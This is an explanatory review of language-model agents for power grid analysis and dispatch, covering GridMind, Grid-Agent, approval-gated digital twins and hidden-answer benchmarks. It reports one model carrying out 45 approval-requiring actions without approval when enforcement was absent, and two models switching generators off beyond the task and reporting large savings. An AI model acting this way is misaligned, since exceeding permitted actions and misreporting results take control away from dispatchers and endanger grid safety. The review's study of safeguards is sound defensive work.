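*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early agent from Argonne National Laboratory. One part handles optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator outputs using the full alternating-current equations, and another handles contingency analysis. A planner sends each request to the right part, and both parts work from the same stored record of the grid.

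The published logs record a request to solve a 118-node test grid and find its most critical equipment. The model matched the request to a function that solves a standard case. An open-source simulator loaded the grid, which has 53 generators and 186 lines and transformers, and solved it in 3.4 seconds. A validation program scored the solution 7.2 out of 10. The model's written report arrived 26 seconds later.

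The contingency analysis covered all 186 lines and transformers. It found no overloads, but 665 cases of a node's voltage outside its limits. The model then listed the five outages it ranked most critical. After one of them, the voltage at node 117 fell to 0.929 of its nominal value, below the limit of 0.95. The model recommended raising the voltage settings of nearby generators and adding capacitors.

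The example also contains an error that should have stopped the analysis. The generators produced 3,868 MW while customers used 4,242 MW, a gap of about 374 MW. GridMind is designed to require a mismatch below 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on the usual 100 MW base. The model's output included a warning about the gap and advice to investigate it, but the solution still passed the validation program and the contingency analysis went ahead. The highest line loading was also only 4 per cent of the limit, which suggests that the limits were placeholders. If they were, the finding of no overloads is little evidence that the lines could carry the power safely.

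Jin and colleagues also had six models, all from 2025 or earlier, rank the outages on this grid. This took between 25 and 93 seconds. Five of the models listed the same five outages and reported a maximum overload of 137 per cent. GPT-5 Mini listed line 9 instead of line 6 and reported a maximum of 165 per cent. The other four outages are on both lists, so if the models measured the same thing, the higher figure must come from line 9 and the other five models all missed the worst overload. Sorting the simulated outages by a fixed rule would have avoided this.

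### Trying a fix on a copy of the grid

GridMind analyzes a grid, while *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also tries to fix it. A planning agent receives a list of violations and permitted actions, then proposes a sequence of steps. Its instructions are to prefer switching lines, then using batteries, then cutting demand. Another program applies the steps to a copy of the grid. A validation agent reruns the power flow and checks whether the violations are gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan has not improved the grid, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and the planner tries again.

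The tests used six models that are now old. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, resolved every scenario, some of which began with more than a dozen violations. The two smallest resolved 63 and 44 per cent of the scenarios. The fastest model took under 6 seconds on average, and the larger ones took more than 16.

These results provide little evidence about dispatch on a large grid. The test grids had between 14 and 69 nodes, and only the 30-node one was a transmission grid. The planner could also place new batteries anywhere, which a dispatcher cannot do in a few minutes. No grid had more than nine controllable elements. If all nine were switches, a simulator could try all 512 combinations within seconds. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with conventional optimisers to future work.

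Rojas and colleagues tested a similar agent on 39 faults, using the older model GPT-4o. The agent removed every violation in 17 cases. Its success rate fell from 62 per cent on a 14-node grid to 46 per cent on 30 nodes and 23 per cent on 57, while the average number of tool calls rose from 13 to more than 42. Checking each attempt with a solver prevented failed fixes from being counted as successes, but it didn't help the model find better ones.

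### Which agents check before they answer

The tutorial compares published agents by whether an answer must pass a separate check before the agent gives it. GridMind, X-GridAgent and RePower only relay what the solver returns. Grid-Agent has a partial check, because it tests each fix but has no firm rule for what to do when the tests fail. PowerGraph-LLM has no solver, and the model predicts the numbers itself. The tutorial rates only its own agents as fully meeting the standard.

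The authors were evaluating their own work, but GridMind's 374 MW gap supports their judgement of that system. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) also ranks Grid-Agent above GridMind and X-GridAgent, because Grid-Agent tests fixes on a copy of the grid and can undo them.

Even if an agent's report is accurate, the agent still needs permission to act. Rojas and colleagues therefore separate tools that only read or compute from tools that change something, such as by sending a control command. They recommend requiring simulation, rule checks or a person's approval before an agent can use the second group.

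### Why a valid command can be unsafe

Software can easily check a command's format. It can confirm that the line exists, that the number is within the generator's range and that no field is missing, but these checks don't show how the command will affect the grid.

In the three-node grid from the first section, "open line A-B" is always a valid command. If the generator at A is producing 90 MW and all lines are in service, the power moves to line A-C, which can carry it. If A is producing 120 MW, the same command overloads A-C. If A-C has already failed, opening A-B cuts off the customers at C from A.

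Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, therefore puts a program between the language model and the grid's controls. For a proposed action a and an estimated grid state x, the rule is

release a only if its format is valid and f(x, a) is in S

Here f predicts the state after the action, and S is the set of states in which the grid stays connected and line flows, generator outputs and disconnected demand are within their limits. If an action fails the check, the program takes no action on the grid, lists the limits that the proposed action would break and passes the decision to a person or another approved controller. On a 14-node grid, 95 per cent of the checks took less than half a millisecond. Rafy also found that the check accepts some unsafe actions when its ratings or measurements are wrong.

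### How these checks compare with a control room's

The table compares what has to pass before an action counts as acceptable.

| Check | Grid-Agent | TwinGridShield | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads after the action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voltage after the action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect of a further equipment failure | Not described | No | Yes |
| Wrong measurements or line status | Not described | No | Yes, but some errors pass |
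| Approval by a person | Not described | Only after a rejection | Yes at PJM, no in Australia |

The most serious gap is that GridMind doesn't require a dispatch to pass a contingency test. The cheapest dispatch in the three-node grid, for example, would pass a check of the present state but fail the N-1 test. Adding the requirement should be easy, since GridMind can already run contingency analysis on request.

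Data quality is harder to add to these tests. A standard test grid comes with a complete and correct description, so an agent tested on one never has to notice that a line's recorded status is wrong, as it was at MISO in 2003. Comparing the agent's answer with the solver's output wouldn't reveal such an error, because the solver uses the same record.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes the most developed approval step, in a system built on a software copy of the Greek transmission grid. The model can only propose calls to approved tools. The operator must approve any call that would change something before it runs, and each approval works once, for one tool with one set of inputs. Approval to reduce a generator's output by 20 MW therefore can't authorise a reduction of 200 MW. The software also fills in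 every number in the answer from the tools' results, so the model can't alter them.

These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. Without the enforcing software, one of these models carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without getting it. This is strong evidence for enforcing approval outside the model instead of relying on instructions to it. The main model still failed 6.3 per cent of its tasks. The approval rule guarantees only that a person decides, and a dispatcher who sees no contingency results may approve an unsafe action.

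A dispatcher would probably have time to refuse a single proposal, because PJM allows 15 minutes to bring a line back below its emergency rating. An agent that takes 90 seconds leaves more than 13 minutes to check the plan and move generators. But in the five-minute dispatch cycle, the same 90 seconds would take half of the roughly three minutes that PJM's dispatchers had for checking in 2019. The grid may also change while the dispatcher is reading, so the software should repeat the contingency analysis just before it sends an approved action.

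### Tests with hidden answers

An agent can write a convincing report that leaves out the most dangerous failures. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore score agents against answers that the agents can't see. In the one that Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, describe, the agent looks for the worst double outages on a 39-node grid. There are 1,035 possible pairs, but the agent may simulate only 80 and submit 20. A hidden program simulates all of them and calculates

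score = (number of the 20 worst pairs that the agent both simulated and submitted) / 20

The benchmark's authors ran each method on eight versions of the grid with different loads and generator outputs.

| Method | Average score | Severity of the worst pair simulated, compared with the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the most heavily loaded pairs first | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
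| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 found about six of the 20 worst pairs, while the simple loading rule found about ten. GPT-5.5 had a tool that provided the ranking behind that rule, so it could have matched the result by simulating the top 80 pairs. Its score also varied a lot between versions of the grid. Command-R simulated some of the severe pairs but usually failed to submit a report.

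Agents could also propose changes in generation to make the outages less severe, but none of the language models did. A simple script that proposed such changes reduced the severity of the worst 20 outages by about 8 per cent. The benchmark uses the linear model, so it doesn't test voltage. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, covers dynamic studies and tests whether an agent can find errors in the models those studies rely on.

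Strong models did much better on smaller, self-contained problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of task, from calculating fault currents to scheduling generators on a small local grid. A program checks each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the model's explanation. It also creates new cases from a private random seed, so models can't have seen them in training. In June 2026, the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 and Cursor's agent each gave valid answers to all 41 hidden cases. A perfect result on 41 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent, and the test networks had only a few nodes.

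Smaller or cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1 on the public cases. Their errors included a fault current a thousand times too small and schedules that broke battery limits. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 with one program and 0.44 with another, so an operator has to test the complete agent and retest it after changing any part.

The benchmark contained a mistake. In one case, all three agents tested correctly located a fault on the same section of line, but the scoring program marked them wrong. Trashchenkov had checked the scoring program against a reference solver, but both used the same faulty function, so their results matched. A control room could have this problem if the agent's solver and the safety check share code, which is a good reason to write them independently.

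### Agents that change the task

In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four models from 2026 to find a cheaper dispatch for a 200-node grid modelled on part of Illinois by adjusting generators' outputs. This was a trick question, because the dispatch was already the cheapest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that they had found no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed which generators were running, which they had not been asked to do, and reported savings of 37 and 35 per cent.

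An overload check would miss this kind of error if the new dispatch satisfied every limit. Switching off generators could still cause problems, because they may provide reserve or voltage control and can take hours to restart. The check should therefore also compare the agent's actions with those the dispatcher allowed. In this case, a rule against starting or stopping generators would have been enough to catch the error.

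The same models also had to look for critical single-line outages. All four found the one that raised costs most. Three found that losing the line between nodes 29 and 30 left the optimisation with no valid solution. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopped after seven rounds and reported no such case. Conventional contingency analysis would have tested every outage on its list.

### Where a language model might help

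The case for adding a language model is weak where an optimiser already exists. On 20 days of electric-car charging data, Rojas and colleagues' agent produced exactly the same schedules as the solver it called, but took about 30 seconds, while the solver alone took less than one. Konjicija and Peleš report that each call to a language model took 20 to 30 seconds, while a power flow simulation took about 0.02 seconds. The simulator could test the loss of each line on their grid about four times during one call.

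The better argument for these agents is that much of the work happens before and after the solver runs. Rojas and colleagues say that engineers spend most of their time preparing data, setting up cases and writing reports. Konjicija and Peleš point to questions that are easy to ask but hard to write as an optimisation, such as which group of lines is weakest under stress. But some of their examples need only a short script. For instance, a program can find the demand at which a grid has no valid dispatch by raising demand until the solver fails.

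Agents are more promising for handling unusual events because the important facts may arrive by telephone. Suppose a repair crew in the three-node grid tells the dispatcher that line A-C must stay out of service for another hour. An agent could mark the line as out, rerun the dispatch and find that A may send only 100 MW over the remaining path. The generator at C would have to produce the other 50 MW, at a total cost of $5,500 an hour, and keep enough reserve to serve C alone. The dispatcher only has to confirm that the agent recorded the right line and time, since the solver calculates the dispatch.

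An agent could also find the procedure that applies and explain the result. But *PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models struggled when a task involved more than one device, and that many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. An agent may therefore quote the correct procedure but apply it incorrectly, and a clear explanation can make a bad plan more persuasive.

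These evaluations scored agents working alone, so they can't show whether dispatchers make better decisions with an agent's help. A simulator test could answer this by having dispatchers work through the same unusual events with the agent and with only their ordinary tools, then comparing how many unsafe instructions they catch.
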